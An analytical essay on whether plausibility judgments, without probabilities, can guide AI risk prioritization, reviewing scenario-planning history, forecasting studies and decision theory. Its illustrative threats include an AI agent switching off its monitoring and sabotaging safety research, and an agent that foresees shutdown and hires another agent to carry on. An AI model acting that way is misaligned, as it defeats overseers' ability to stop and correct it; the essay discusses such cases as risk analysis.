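# Whether plausibility judgments without probabilities can guide AI risk prioritization

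## The claim that futures should be ranked by plausibility

Risk prioritization means deciding which dangers should receive limited money, staff and time. This is unusually hard for AI, because many of the harms that most worry researchers have never happened, so there are no past cases to count. Suppose a small research team can fund only one project next year, and it is considering three threats. An AI model might help a few people with modest training make a dangerous pathogen. An AI agent that runs a company's computers might switch off the software that monitors it and sabotage the company's safety research. Or firms and governments might hand over so many decisions to AI systems, over many years, that people lose the ability to take them back. The team has to choose even though its members' probability estimates for each threat differ a hundredfold and nobody can defend a number against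 a colleague who doubts it.

Many foresight practitioners, who help organisations think about the long-run future, would tell the team to stop asking for probabilities and judge each future by how plausible it is. Some AI risk researchers have begun to adopt that advice. How much it can help the team depends on what choosing among threats requires.

### What a priority depends on

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how an AI system could lead to a particular harm. Each of the team's three threats would be a threat model if written out in full. A scenario describes one way the future could unfold, usually in more detail than a forecast, and may contain several threats or none. A credence is a person's degree of confidence in a claim, expressed as a probability, and the probabilities that the team cannot agree on are credences. Someone can hold a credence without any record of past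 cases, though a record makes it much easier to defend. The expected loss from a harm is its probability multiplied by its size, so a 1% chance of an accident that would kill a million people has an expected loss of 10,000 deaths.

Expected loss measures how large a risk is, but the team also needs to know how much of that risk its project would remove. If a threat has probability *p* and harm *h*, and a unit of effort would reduce these to *p′* and *h′*, then the effort is worth *ph − p′h′*. Suppose the pathogen has a probability of 10% and the sabotage 2%, and either would do 1,000 units of harm. Their expected losses are 100 and 20. Large institutions already work on pathogens, so one more project might only lower that probability from 10% to 9.9%, which removes 1 unit of expected loss. Hardly anyone works on the sabotage, so the same money might halve its probability, which removes 10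 units. The team should fund the work on sabotage, even though the pathogen is the larger risk.

Setting priorities well requires considering how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, and how much a unit of effort would change either. Plausibility is relevant at most to likelihood. A team that ranked risks by plausibility alone, or by probability alone, would ignore how bad each harm would be and how much its effort could change.

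### From RAND to Shell

The advice to prefer plausibility comes from scenario planning, which Herman Kahn and his colleagues developed in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) describes Kahn's scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events, much like a film synopsis, that traced different paths to a nuclear war. Military planners needed something like this. *Potential surprise theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* (Derbyshire, 2016) points out that new weapons took years to develop, and that nobody knew what world they would enter or what the Soviet Union would build in response. Kahn offered his scenarios as aids to thought and did not include probabilities in them.

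Two corporate planners, Ian Wilson at General Electric and Pierre Wack at Royal Dutch Shell, then brought the method into business. Kahn's scenarios described a sequence of events, whereas theirs described a future state, such as the consumer market in 1980 or the oil trade in 2000, regardless of the steps that led there. A threat model is closer to Kahn's kind of scenario. Wilson's team attached intuitive probabilities to its four scenarios, but Wack's team refused to. Wack's version became the famous one after the oil crisis of 1973, which Shell's planners had seen coming, and Wilson later gave up probabilities too.

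After retiring, Wack (1985) argued in *Scenarios*, a *Harvard Business Review* article, that forecasts are dangerous because they are often right. They are often right because the world often stays much as it was, but they fail at turning points, when a company needs them most. In the summer of 1981, five prominent forecasters' median prediction was that the US economy would grow by 2.1% the following year, but it shrank by 1.8%. Wack wanted managers to understand the forces at work in the oil market, and thought a single forecast would only stop them thinking.

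Wack's account still involves a good deal of probability. In 1972 Shell's planners presented two families of scenarios. In one, which they considered the most likely outcome, producing countries held back oil and prices rose sharply. The other was meant to test the managers' belief that supply would keep up with demand. Its best-known scenario, "three miracles", required three extremely unlikely things to happen together, including a run of luck in exploration. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding the necessary reserves at 30% in each oil province, and very low in all of them at once. (If three provinces had independent 30% chances, all three would succeed less than 3% of the time.) According to Wack, the improbability of this scenario made managers see how disruptive the coming change would be. Derbyshire's statement that scenario planning at Shell used plausibility exclusively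 may fairly describe the finished scenarios, but it does not fit the argument that persuaded the board.

Intuitive Logics, which most planners now regard as the standard method, uses plausibility only to limit how extreme an outcome may be. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) describes its eight stages. Participants choose an issue, list the forces that drive it, and group those forces into clusters of cause and effect. For each cluster, they name the two most extreme outcomes that they still find plausible. They then rank the clusters by uncertainty and impact, and cross the top two to make a grid of four futures, which they write up as stories. Participants therefore rank driving forces rather than futures, and plausibility does not decide the order.

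### The dispute over probabilities

Van der Helm (2006), in *Towards a clarification of probability, possibility and plausibility*, criticized futures practitioners for using "probable", "possible" and "plausible" interchangeably, and argued that distinguishing them would give futures work a clearer purpose. Roughly, a future is possible if nothing rules it out, plausible if someone can give a believable account of how it would come about, and probable if it is likely to happen. An asteroid strike next year is possible but improbable. "Plausible" is the hardest of the three to pin down, and foresight writers define it in conflicting ways.

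The dispute over whether to attach probabilities to scenarios is older, and Millett presents both sides. Planners in the Shell tradition hold that scenarios exist to widen the range of futures a company prepares for. They think assigning probabilities would narrow that range, because everyone would plan for the most likely scenario, even though the least likely may threaten the company most. They also argue that numbers suggest a precision nobody has, and that teams can agree on which scenarios are plausible but rarely on how probable they are.

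These objections vary in strength. An unlikely scenario may matter most, but expected loss already accounts for this by multiplying probability by the size of the loss. The objection counts against ranking by probability alone, and equally against ranking by plausibility alone. The point about agreement could be a reason against using plausibility. Two people who put a threat at 1% and at 40% may both call it plausible, which would hide their disagreement without resolving it.

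Millett favours probabilities. He has worked on more than 100 scenario projects, most of them using a probability-based method from the Battelle research institute. Battelle's planners listed up to 24 factors, gave each one two to four possible outcomes, and assigned every outcome a starting probability. Experts judged how far each outcome would raise or lower the chances of the others, and a computer program used those judgments to work out which combinations came up most often. In Millett's experience, planners promise to treat all scenarios equally, but executives drift towards the ones they find most interesting, which tend to reflect the company's culture and wishes. Assigning probabilities makes executives consider likely futures that they dislike. It also requires people to explain their judgments, which exposes assumptions that a good story can hide, and gives them estimates to revise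 when they get new information.

Yet Millett's answer to the question in his title is only "Yes, when...". He says planners should use probabilities when they have the time and budget, when the team is comfortable with them, and when the company's culture respects numbers. These conditions all concern the audience. He doesn't include whether the probabilities are likely to be any good, which is the AI team's whole difficulty. The evidence on both sides is also mostly the experience of consultants with a method to defend.

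A third position is that the two camps have exaggerated their differences. Rafael Ramírez and Cynthia Selin argued this in 2014 after tracing the history of both words. *The Aesthetics of Story-telling as a Technology of the Plausible*, by Eidinow and Ramirez, summarises their findings. In the sixteenth century, "plausibility" could mean a disposition to approve, and the word is still associated with appearing credible. Probability developed differently from the end of the seventeenth century, first as a kind of inference for cases where experience is insufficient and then as a branch of mathematics. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Bayes's work blurred the distinction again by letting a probability represent a degree of belief. Ramírez and Selin observed that scenario scholars who championed either word often overlooked how powerful the other approach could be. They urged planners to find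 more ways to combine the approaches instead of treating them as alternatives.

Some experimental evidence suggests that judgments of plausibility and probability differ less than planners suppose. Derbyshire and colleagues ran a simulated scenario exercise in which people gave extreme values for quantities such as British deaths from coronavirus. People asked for extreme but "plausible" values gave answers that did not differ significantly from those of people asked for extreme but "probable" ones. Only people asked for "surprising" values gave more extreme answers. The experiment tested the size of estimates rather than the ranking of threats, but it suggests that asking about plausibility instead of probability may not change people's judgments.

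Scenario planning practice has changed less than the argument about it. Ramírez, Churchhouse and colleagues (2017) argue in *Using Scenario Planning to Reshape Strategy* that nobody can assign precise probabilities to scenarios in turbulent conditions. Their Oxford method instead looks for scenarios that a group finds plausible, challenging and useful. But they explain "plausible" as neither too improbable nor too familiar, so the method still relies on a rough judgment of probability.

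### Screening, ranking and weighting

The advice to go by plausibility can mean at least three things, and they ask very different amounts of the word.

The mildest version of the claim is that plausibility should *screen* threats, so that the team considers a threat only if someone can give a plausible account of how it would happen. Some filter of this sort is unavoidable. Convergence Analysis, a research group that has applied scenario planning to AI risk, describes a study by Kilian and colleagues that split the future of AI into 14 uncertain features with 47 possible values in total. These values combine into more than 15 million scenarios, which the researchers reduced to four using a computer and a survey of experts' forecasts.

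A stronger claim is that plausibility should *rank* the threats that remain. This requires an ordinal judgment, meaning one about which of two threats is more plausible but not by how much. The strongest claim is that plausibility should *weight* effort, so that a threat twice as plausible gets twice the money, other things equal. This requires "twice as plausible" to have a definite meaning. Anyone who can weight threats can also rank them, but a ranking does not determine the weights. If the team finds the pathogen most plausible, the sabotage next and the slow loss of control least, that order is compatible with a budget split of 90–9–1 or 34–33–33.

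One can consistently accept screening and reject the rest, and most scenario planners appear to do so. Urueña López (2019), in *Understanding "plausibility"*, notes that the literature presents plausibility as a necessary but not sufficient criterion for a scenario, which makes it a filter. The engine maker Rolls-Royce, one of Ramírez and colleagues' cases, began with 12 scenarios for 2040 and ended with three, none ranked above another. It then required every investment proposal to show how it would fare in all three, and rejected those that did not. Someone who favors probabilities can also accept screening, because they need a list of threats to assign probabilities to, and searching for plausible accounts is one way to make that list.

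The claim that futures should be *ranked* by plausibility thus goes further than the practice used to support it. Planners at Rolls-Royce or Shell could stop at screening because a company can test one strategy against several futures and keep it if it does tolerably in all of them. The AI team can do the same if some project would help against all three threats. Otherwise it must favour one threat over the others, and treating them as equals gives it no way to choose. Convergence Analysis faces the same problem. It acknowledges that an ideal strategy would work in every scenario but that most will work only in some, and someone then has to decide which scenarios are more likely.

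Screening is the most modest of the three claims, but its mistakes can do the most harm, since a threat that fails the test gets no effort at all. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at NASA's Johnson Space Center, where planners drew up scenarios that included the growing abilities of private space companies. Many of the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006, they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, in which the centre stayed as dominant as ever. Fourteen years later, a private company, SpaceX, was flying NASA's astronauts to the space station.

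## The case against probabilities for AI catastrophe, and the reply that every choice implies one

Wack and Wilson gave up probabilities for oil prices and consumer markets, which have long histories. AI catastrophe has no history, so the case against assigning it a probability is stronger. The best-known version of that case is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that estimates of existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) are guesses, and that governments should not restrict AI development based on them.

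Their objection is fairly narrow, since they accept that one-off events can have probabilities in principle and think forecasts of existential risk may help companies and other private decision-makers. By that standard, the research team with money for one project may use probabilities. But if the numbers are guesses, the team has reason to doubt them too.

### No past cases to count

Forecasters usually get a probability by counting similar past cases, which they call a reference class. A car insurer, for example, looks at past accidents among similar drivers. People have proposed several reference classes for extinction by AI, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on the most important questions, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose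 control of it. They admit that the difference from other forecasts is one of degree, since choosing a reference class takes some intuition even in car insurance. It takes more for wars and revolutions, and they think AI extinction is further from any known case than those are.

A forecaster without past cases can sometimes work from a theory. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike large enough to end civilisation, but astronomers can extrapolate from the thousands of small impacts they have observed. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that used a different method. It broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures, gave each a probability, and combined these into an estimate for the whole. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that this method does not transfer easily to AI, because it requires engineers to list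 in advance the ways a system might fail, and nobody can write that list for a general-purpose AI system operating in open-ended settings.

That leaves judgment. A forecaster considers everything she knows and names a credence, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

### Experts who differ by a factor of 250

Experts disagree about the risk of AI catastrophe, which gives a policymaker less reason to trust their judgments without knowing where they came from. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on risks to humanity. Hadshar and the institute report that 169 people took part over five months. Some were experts on particular risks, and the rest were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for persuading each other. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance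 that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Among the AI experts, a quarter said 12% or more, and a quarter said 0.25% or less.

To find out why, the institute then recruited 11 people who were "concerned" about AI and 11 who were "skeptical" (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The skeptics were mostly superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts recommended by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as extinction, or a collapse that would hold the world's population below one million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

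The median concerned participant initially put the probability of AI catastrophe at 25%, and the median skeptic put it at 0.10%, a 250-fold difference. The two groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, with the median skeptic putting in 80 hours. At the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. The debate accounted for little of even this small change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

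The researchers chose these people because they disagreed, so the gap does not measure how far experts differ in general. But both groups summarised each other's arguments well, which shows that capable people can understand each other and still remain very far apart. Part of the dispute was about timing. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. When the researchers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the median estimates were 40% among concerned participants and 30% among skeptics.

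The institute's newer work uses a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from 339 experts about many aspects of AI progress. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from individual experts' uncertainty. In May and June 2026 the institute asked the panel how likely it is that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10% if it is rapid (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). A single figure would leave out this fivefold difference, which comes from one assumption about the next few years. The 2023 study asked about a much more severe catastrophe, so its figures are not comparable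 with these.

Whether such disagreement matters depends on the decision. Hadshar reports that both groups in the 2022 tournament still made AI a priority for extra resources. One skeptic in the later study wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policy response. This is reassuring for someone deciding whether AI risk deserves attention at all, but it does little to help a team choose among three AI threats, because the forecasts cover AI as a whole and don't compare specific threats.

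### Answers that change with the question

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimate was a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100, and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to give their estimates as "1 in X". The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The AI estimate was 600,000 times lower than the original 2%.

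The follow-up both changed the scale and added examples, so it cannot show which change moved the answers. People may have stayed above 1% in the original survey because they rarely meet smaller percentages, or the examples of lightning and the president may have lowered their later answers. Either way, most of them cannot have had a settled figure in mind. The institute did not repeat the test on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees expected a smaller effect on them, since most experts have already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to handling odds. That seems right, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still be a factor of 600, larger than the gap between the concerned and the skeptical groups.

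The format of a probability affects both the people who produce it and the people who read it. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find a 5% chance less alarming than a 1 in 20 chance, though the two are equal.

Even the same set of answers can be summarized by very different numbers. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to an adapted version of the question. These people had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, which probably explains much of the difference. But they also picked from percentage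 ranges instead of writing in a number, and their question had an added qualification.

The institute also had trouble with wording. In 2025 it asked its panel what share of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI's development. The average expert's answer was 23%, which the institute at first reported as the probability of rapid progress. It corrected the report after critics pointed out that predicting what colleagues will say is different from estimating how likely rapid progress is.

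### Numbers that nobody can check

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, objects that a single probability mixes uncertainty from randomness with uncertainty from ignorance. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's probability of an AI catastrophe.) For example, a person might give a 50% chance both to a fair coin landing heads and to a team winning in a sport she has never watched, though she knows far more about the coin. Lohn argues that ignorance dominates in AI risk, and proposes that experts also report Belief, which measures the evidence for a catastrophe, and Plausibility, which measures the absence of evidence against one.

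Listeners may also interpret a number differently from how the forecaster meant it. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say that 15% is about a thousand times higher than what they would call optimistic. They suspect that experts turn vague fears into precise numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

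A calculated probability can mislead as well. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is only the probability of a disaster *if the argument behind it is sound*. The full probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a calculation puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the calculation contains a serious error. If the disaster would have a one in a thousand chance given such an error, the total is about one in a million, and almost all of it comes from the possible error. Allowing for error can also lower an estimate, as it would if an argument made catastrophe nearly certain. In either case, the result depends on separate judgments about how likely an error is and how likely the disaster would be if there were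 one.

Forecasters in other fields can answer such doubts with their track records. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a track record is hard to rely on for rare events. Forecaster F always knows and reports an event's true probability. Forecaster G does the same but never reports less than 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. If they forecast separate sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that F would outscore G on one common scoring rule, and about a trillion on another.

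Those figures depend heavily on the design of the test, in which 99% of the questions don't help distinguish F from G. If F and G answered the same questions, all about events with true probabilities below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough under the more sensitive rule. But nobody has a thousand settled questions that resemble an AI catastrophe, and skill at easier questions may not carry over.

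*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, checks forecasts from the institute's 2022 tournament on 38 easier questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. It finds that experts and superforecasters did about equally well. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* adds that participants' accuracy on these questions did not correlate with their beliefs about existential risk. Their records so far therefore give no reason to side with either the more or the less worried participants.

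### Choices as bets

If the team accepts all this and refuses to state any probabilities, it still has to fund something. Defenders of probability reply that its choice will imply probabilities anyway.

Suppose the pathogen and the sabotage would be equally bad, and either project would halve the chance of the threat it addresses. If the team wants to reduce expected loss, funding the sabotage project makes sense only if the sabotage is at least as likely as the pathogen. If the pathogen project would instead cut the chance of the pathogen by only a tenth, funding the sabotage project makes sense as long as the sabotage is at least a fifth as likely as the pathogen. A single choice thus implies a comparison between two probabilities, but many pairs of probabilities would fit it. Narrowing them down takes many choices with different stakes.

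Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s made the idea exact by treating a credence as the price of a bet. Imagine a ticket that pays $100 if an AI agent sabotages a company's safety research before 2030, and nothing otherwise. If Ana would buy or sell this ticket at $20, her credence in the sabotage is 20%. Suppose she would also pay or accept $90 for a ticket that pays $100 if the sabotage does *not* happen. A trader can sell her both tickets for $110. Exactly one will pay out, so she loses $10 whatever happens. If she had priced them at $20 and $70, the trader could have bought both from her for $90 and collected $100. She avoids a guaranteed loss only if her two prices add up to $100, just as the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. Similar bets yield the other basic rules of probability.

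The argument shows only that Ana's prices should be consistent with each other. Prices of $25 and $75 are consistent, as are prices of 10 cents and $99.90, so the trader can exploit neither the concerned group nor the skeptical one. The argument also assumes that Ana has one price at which she would either buy or sell. If she would pay at most $5 for the first ticket and would sell it for no less than $40, the trader cannot exploit her, and she has no single credence.

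### What Savage proved

Bets are an awkward way to measure beliefs about extinction, since nobody could collect. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) starts from preferences among actions instead. Savage described an action by listing the outcome it would have in each state the world might be in. Funding the sabotage project, for example, protects a company's research if an AI agent would otherwise have attacked it, and wastes money if no agent would have. He then set conditions on a person's preferences. The main ones are:

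- She can compare any two actions, and if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- When two actions have the same outcome in some states, she ignores those states in choosing between them.
- How much she values an outcome does not depend on which state she gets it in, and which event she would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize.
- No outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.

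Savage could infer her beliefs from such preferences. If she chooses to have a prize depend on the sabotage rather than on the pathogen attack, she treats the sabotage as more likely. Her probability for the sabotage can be estimated by comparing it with a draw from 100 numbered tickets. Suppose she would rather have the prize depend on the sabotage than on drawing ticket 1 or 2, but prefers the draw if ticket 3 also wins. Her probability is then between 2% and 3%, and a lottery with more tickets would narrow the range. Savage proved that anyone who meets all his conditions chooses as if she had exactly one set of probabilities and one scale of values, and always took the action with the highest expected value.

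"As if" means that the probability describes a pattern in her preferences. The theorem does not show that she has evidence for it. A funder who consistently spent her whole budget preparing for an alien invasion could meet every condition of the theorem.

Inferring a funder's probabilities from their choices also requires knowing their values. A funder who gives the sabotage a 2% chance and counts its harm as 1,000 units will make the same choices as one who gives it a 20% chance and counts the harm as 100, because the expected loss is 20 units in both cases. Savage could separate probability from value only by assuming that an outcome is worth the same in every state. This is doubtful for catastrophes, since money is worth nothing to anyone after extinction. A grant therefore most directly reveals how much expected loss the funder thinks it will remove.

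Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that some people treat extinction as almost infinitely bad, because it would prevent all future lives, and so let any probability above zero override every other concern. Savage's theorem gives no support to someone who treats extinction as infinitely bad, because doing so violates the theorem's condition about extreme outcomes.

### Options that nobody can compare

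Some critics of the theorem reject completeness, the condition that a person can compare any two actions. In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann called it perhaps the most questionable of the axioms of expected utility theory.

Suppose the team cannot say whether it prefers the pathogen project or the sabotage project. If it were indifferent between them, an extra $1,000 for the sabotage project would make it prefer that one. If the members still cannot say which they prefer with the extra money, then they neither preferred one of the original projects nor were indifferent between them, which completeness does not allow. This seems to describe people whose estimates for each threat differ a hundredfold.

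The team can choose without having a preference, for instance by drawing lots, so the fact that it must choose doesn't show that its preferences are complete. A stronger argument for complete preferences is that incomplete ones can cost the team money. Suppose it holds a grant for the sabotage project with the extra $1,000. It agrees to swap this for a grant for the pathogen project, since it prefers neither, and then agrees to swap that for the sabotage grant without the extra $1,000. Each swap looked acceptable, but the team is now $1,000 poorer. However, it can avoid this loss by refusing any swap that would leave it with something worse than an option it has already given up, so consistency doesn't require complete preferences.

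The claim that every choice implies a probability is too strong without completeness, the assumption that a person can compare any two options. Theorists have shown that someone whose preferences are incomplete, but otherwise meet conditions much like Savage's, chooses as if she had a set of probabilities instead of a single one.

### Which objections apply to any number

The objection that a number implies more knowledge than its author has applies to single numbers. Someone who says "between 0.1% and 25%" claims to know little. A range can also show disagreement among experts, although one that wide may not help the team decide which project to fund. The lack of past cases weakens single numbers most. It makes narrow ranges hard to defend too, but even without past cases to count, a person can be confident that a chance is above one in a billion and below 99%.

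The format of a question can affect ranges as well as single estimates, because people also give the ends of a range in answer to a question. If a change of scale can move a median from 2% to 1 in 30 million, it can presumably move an upper limit too. Ranges for very rare events are also hard to check, as are the measures that Lohn recommends. Lohn concedes that Belief and Plausibility, like probability, are "attempts to quantify the unknowable".

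Narayanan and Kapoor also object to any probability estimate on grounds of political legitimacy. They hold that a state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that whoever wants a restriction must justify the estimate behind it. This gives them an answer to the betting argument. Suppose a restriction on AI would cost $10 billion and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. If a government cared only about expected loss and rejected the restriction, it would be acting as if the restriction would lower the chance of catastrophe by less than 1 in 10,000. It would not be committed to that figure if it rejected the restriction because nobody could justify it to the public.

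But Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restrictions on AI development are likely to *increase* existential risk, which is itself a probability judgment about an event with no past cases. They favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. The first reader to comment on their essay asked why policies should not also have to help if the risk is high.

Narayanan and Kapoor have continued to distinguish between kinds of forecast. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they again rejected probabilities of catastrophe as a basis for policy and argued for making society more resilient to whatever happens. Narayanan also co-authored the expert panel study by Murphy and colleagues. This is consistent with the 2024 essay, in which they approved of forecasting milestones in AI progress because people can eventually check the results.

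Most objections to probabilities apply equally to judgments in words. A forecaster who calls the sabotage "more plausible" than the pathogen has no more past cases to draw on than one who says 2%, and no better record. A citizen who would lose some freedom because of the judgment could reject it just as reasonably. Judgments in words are also harder to use and to correct. Jackson and colleagues, including Lohn, observe that without probabilities, scenarios of AI catastrophe are difficult to compare and safeguards are difficult to prioritize. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman of the forecasting platform Metaculus replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that probabilities help hold people to account because they show who keeps making accurate predictions about AI progress.

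## What "plausible" means in foresight and risk analysis

Calling one threat more plausible than another avoids the problems with probabilities only if "plausible" means something other than "probable". But Urueña López found no consensus among writers on scenarios about what the word means or how to measure it.

The definitions differ most for threats that nobody knows much about, which are also the ones for which people recommend using plausibility. Suppose a member of the AI research team proposes a fourth threat. A company gives an AI agent a long task and a budget for outside services. The agent works out that its operators may switch it off before it finishes, so it pays another company's agent to take over if that happens. When the operators later discover that the task is doing serious harm, they switch their agent off, but the other agent continues the harm on computers they don't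 control. The mechanism of this *subcontracting* threat is clear, but suppose nobody has ever seen it happen and a search finds almost no research for or against it.

### Enough evidence that it could happen

Wiek, Keeler and colleagues (2013), in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, call a scenario sufficiently plausible if there is enough evidence to consider it "occurrable". They propose a set of indications of plausibility and illustrate them with scenarios for Phoenix, Arizona.

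Evidence that something could happen is different from evidence that it will. Suppose researchers ran a test in which an agent with a budget hired a second agent just before a shutdown. A single clear result would make subcontracting much more plausible under this definition, but it would be little evidence of how often agents in ordinary companies would do the same. News that companies were giving their agents larger budgets might raise the probability of subcontracting without adding much evidence that an agent is capable of it.

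The word "enough" implies a threshold, which suits screening but doesn't rank the threats that pass, unless someone also compares how far each one exceeds it. The team must also decide what counts as evidence. Subcontracting might pass if a clear mechanism counts, but it fails if only tests and past cases count, because nobody has studied it. A team that then dropped it from the list would have no reason to start studying it.

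### Fit with what people already believe

In psychology, Connell and Keane (2006) argue in *A Model of Plausibility* that people judge how plausible a scenario is by comparing it with what they already know. "The balloon landed on the pin and burst" is plausible because everyone knows that sharp things burst balloons. "The balloon landed on the pin and melted" is less plausible because the reader has to imagine that the pin was extremely hot. In their theory, a scenario becomes more plausible as more separate pieces of knowledge support it, and less plausible if the explanation is long or relies on things the scenario never mentions.

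Connell and Keane built a computer model of this process. It takes two sentences and searches a store of everyday knowledge for chains of conditions that would explain the second sentence in light of the first. It then calculates a score out of 10 from the number of chains, their average length, and how many need no hypothetical additions. Four chains with an average length of three, none hypothetical, score 7.1. Three such chains score 6.5, or 6.1 if one is hypothetical.

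One study compared a model's plausibility scores with people's ratings of 60 pairs of sentences. In the examples here, the first sentence is always "The dress snagged on a nail". Ratings averaged 7.8 when the first event caused the second ("The silk ripped"), 5.5 when the second sentence only described something ("The silk was priceless"), 4.2 when the second event could easily have happened anyway ("The silk glittered"), and 2.0 when the events seemed unrelated ("The silk shrank"). The model's scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the average human ratings. People seem to have rated how well the events connect rather than how common they are, since silk glitters whether or not it has caught on a nail.

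Subcontracting does well by this standard. Most readers know that companies hire contractors and that people arrange cover for their work before they go away. The explanation is short, and its main conjecture is that another company's agent would accept the job. But the story would seem far-fetched to a reader who assumes that switching off a program ends whatever it was doing. Plausibility in this sense depends on what the audience believes, even when those beliefs are false.

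Plausibility also depends on how much work has gone into the story. Eidinow and Ramirez describe how a storyteller revises a scenario in response to one listener's objections until that listener finds it plausible, then takes it to the next listener. They compare this to debugging software. Objections can expose a step that would not work, but the storyteller can also learn from them what a particular audience will accept, which can make the scenario more plausible without any new evidence. A threat that its author has discussed with twenty colleagues would then have an advantage over one written yesterday.

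Two-sentence stories are much simpler than a threat model with five or six steps. *The plausibility transition model for sensemaking* comes somewhat closer to such a model, since it draws on 23 cases of people trying to understand complex situations. It describes them as building a story that moves from one state to the next and judging its plausibility as they go.

### Little surprise if it happened

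The British economist G. L. S. Shackle measured an outcome's plausibility by how little it would surprise someone. Derbyshire, who recommends Shackle's theory as a foundation for scenario planning, explains that a person asks how surprised she would be if the outcome occurred while she still saw the world as she does now. Her answer ranges from zero, for an outcome that seems perfectly possible, to a maximum, for one that seems impossible. She might be very surprised, for example, because she sees many obstacles to the outcome.

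Subcontracting is highly plausible in this sense because nobody on the team can name an obstacle to it, though nobody has looked for one. The team would be equally unsurprised if no agent ever did it, and Shackle's scale allows both an outcome and its opposite to have zero surprise. Probabilities do not allow anything similar, since the two must add up to 1. Zero surprise on both sides can therefore express ignorance, and it avoids Lohn's objection that a single probability mixes ignorance with randomness.

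Shackle thought this was a decisive advantage. Suppose a company sees three ways a project could end and gives them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If someone thinks of a fourth, at least one of these numbers has to fall, even though the original three outcomes seem as possible as before. On the surprise scale, their ratings can stay the same. A defender of probability could reserve some probability for "something else". Shackle replied that this only admits that the list is incomplete, and that the numbers will still need adjusting when a new possibility emerges. His reply seems weak, because the company could take the new outcome's probability from "something else" and leave the other numbers alone.

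The argument matters even less for the AI team, because more than one of its threats can happen. One AI model could help someone make a pathogen in the same year that another sabotages a company's research, so the threats' probabilities don't have to add up to 1. The team can add subcontracting to its list without lowering the probability of any other threat.

Derbyshire's other main argument is that no series of trials can supply a probability for a "crucial" decision, which changes the circumstances in which people make it and so can never be repeated. Shell's decision to cut its refining capacity before the oil crises was one. This argument counts against probabilities based on frequencies, but not against credences.

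The surprise scale can also underrate threats that could happen in many ways. Suppose an AI agent could sabotage a company's research by ten independent routes, each with a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%. Under Shackle's rules, an event that could happen in several ways is only as plausible as the most plausible of them, so the other nine routes add nothing to the plausibility of sabotage. A threat with a single 10% route would probably rank higher, though it is a quarter as likely.

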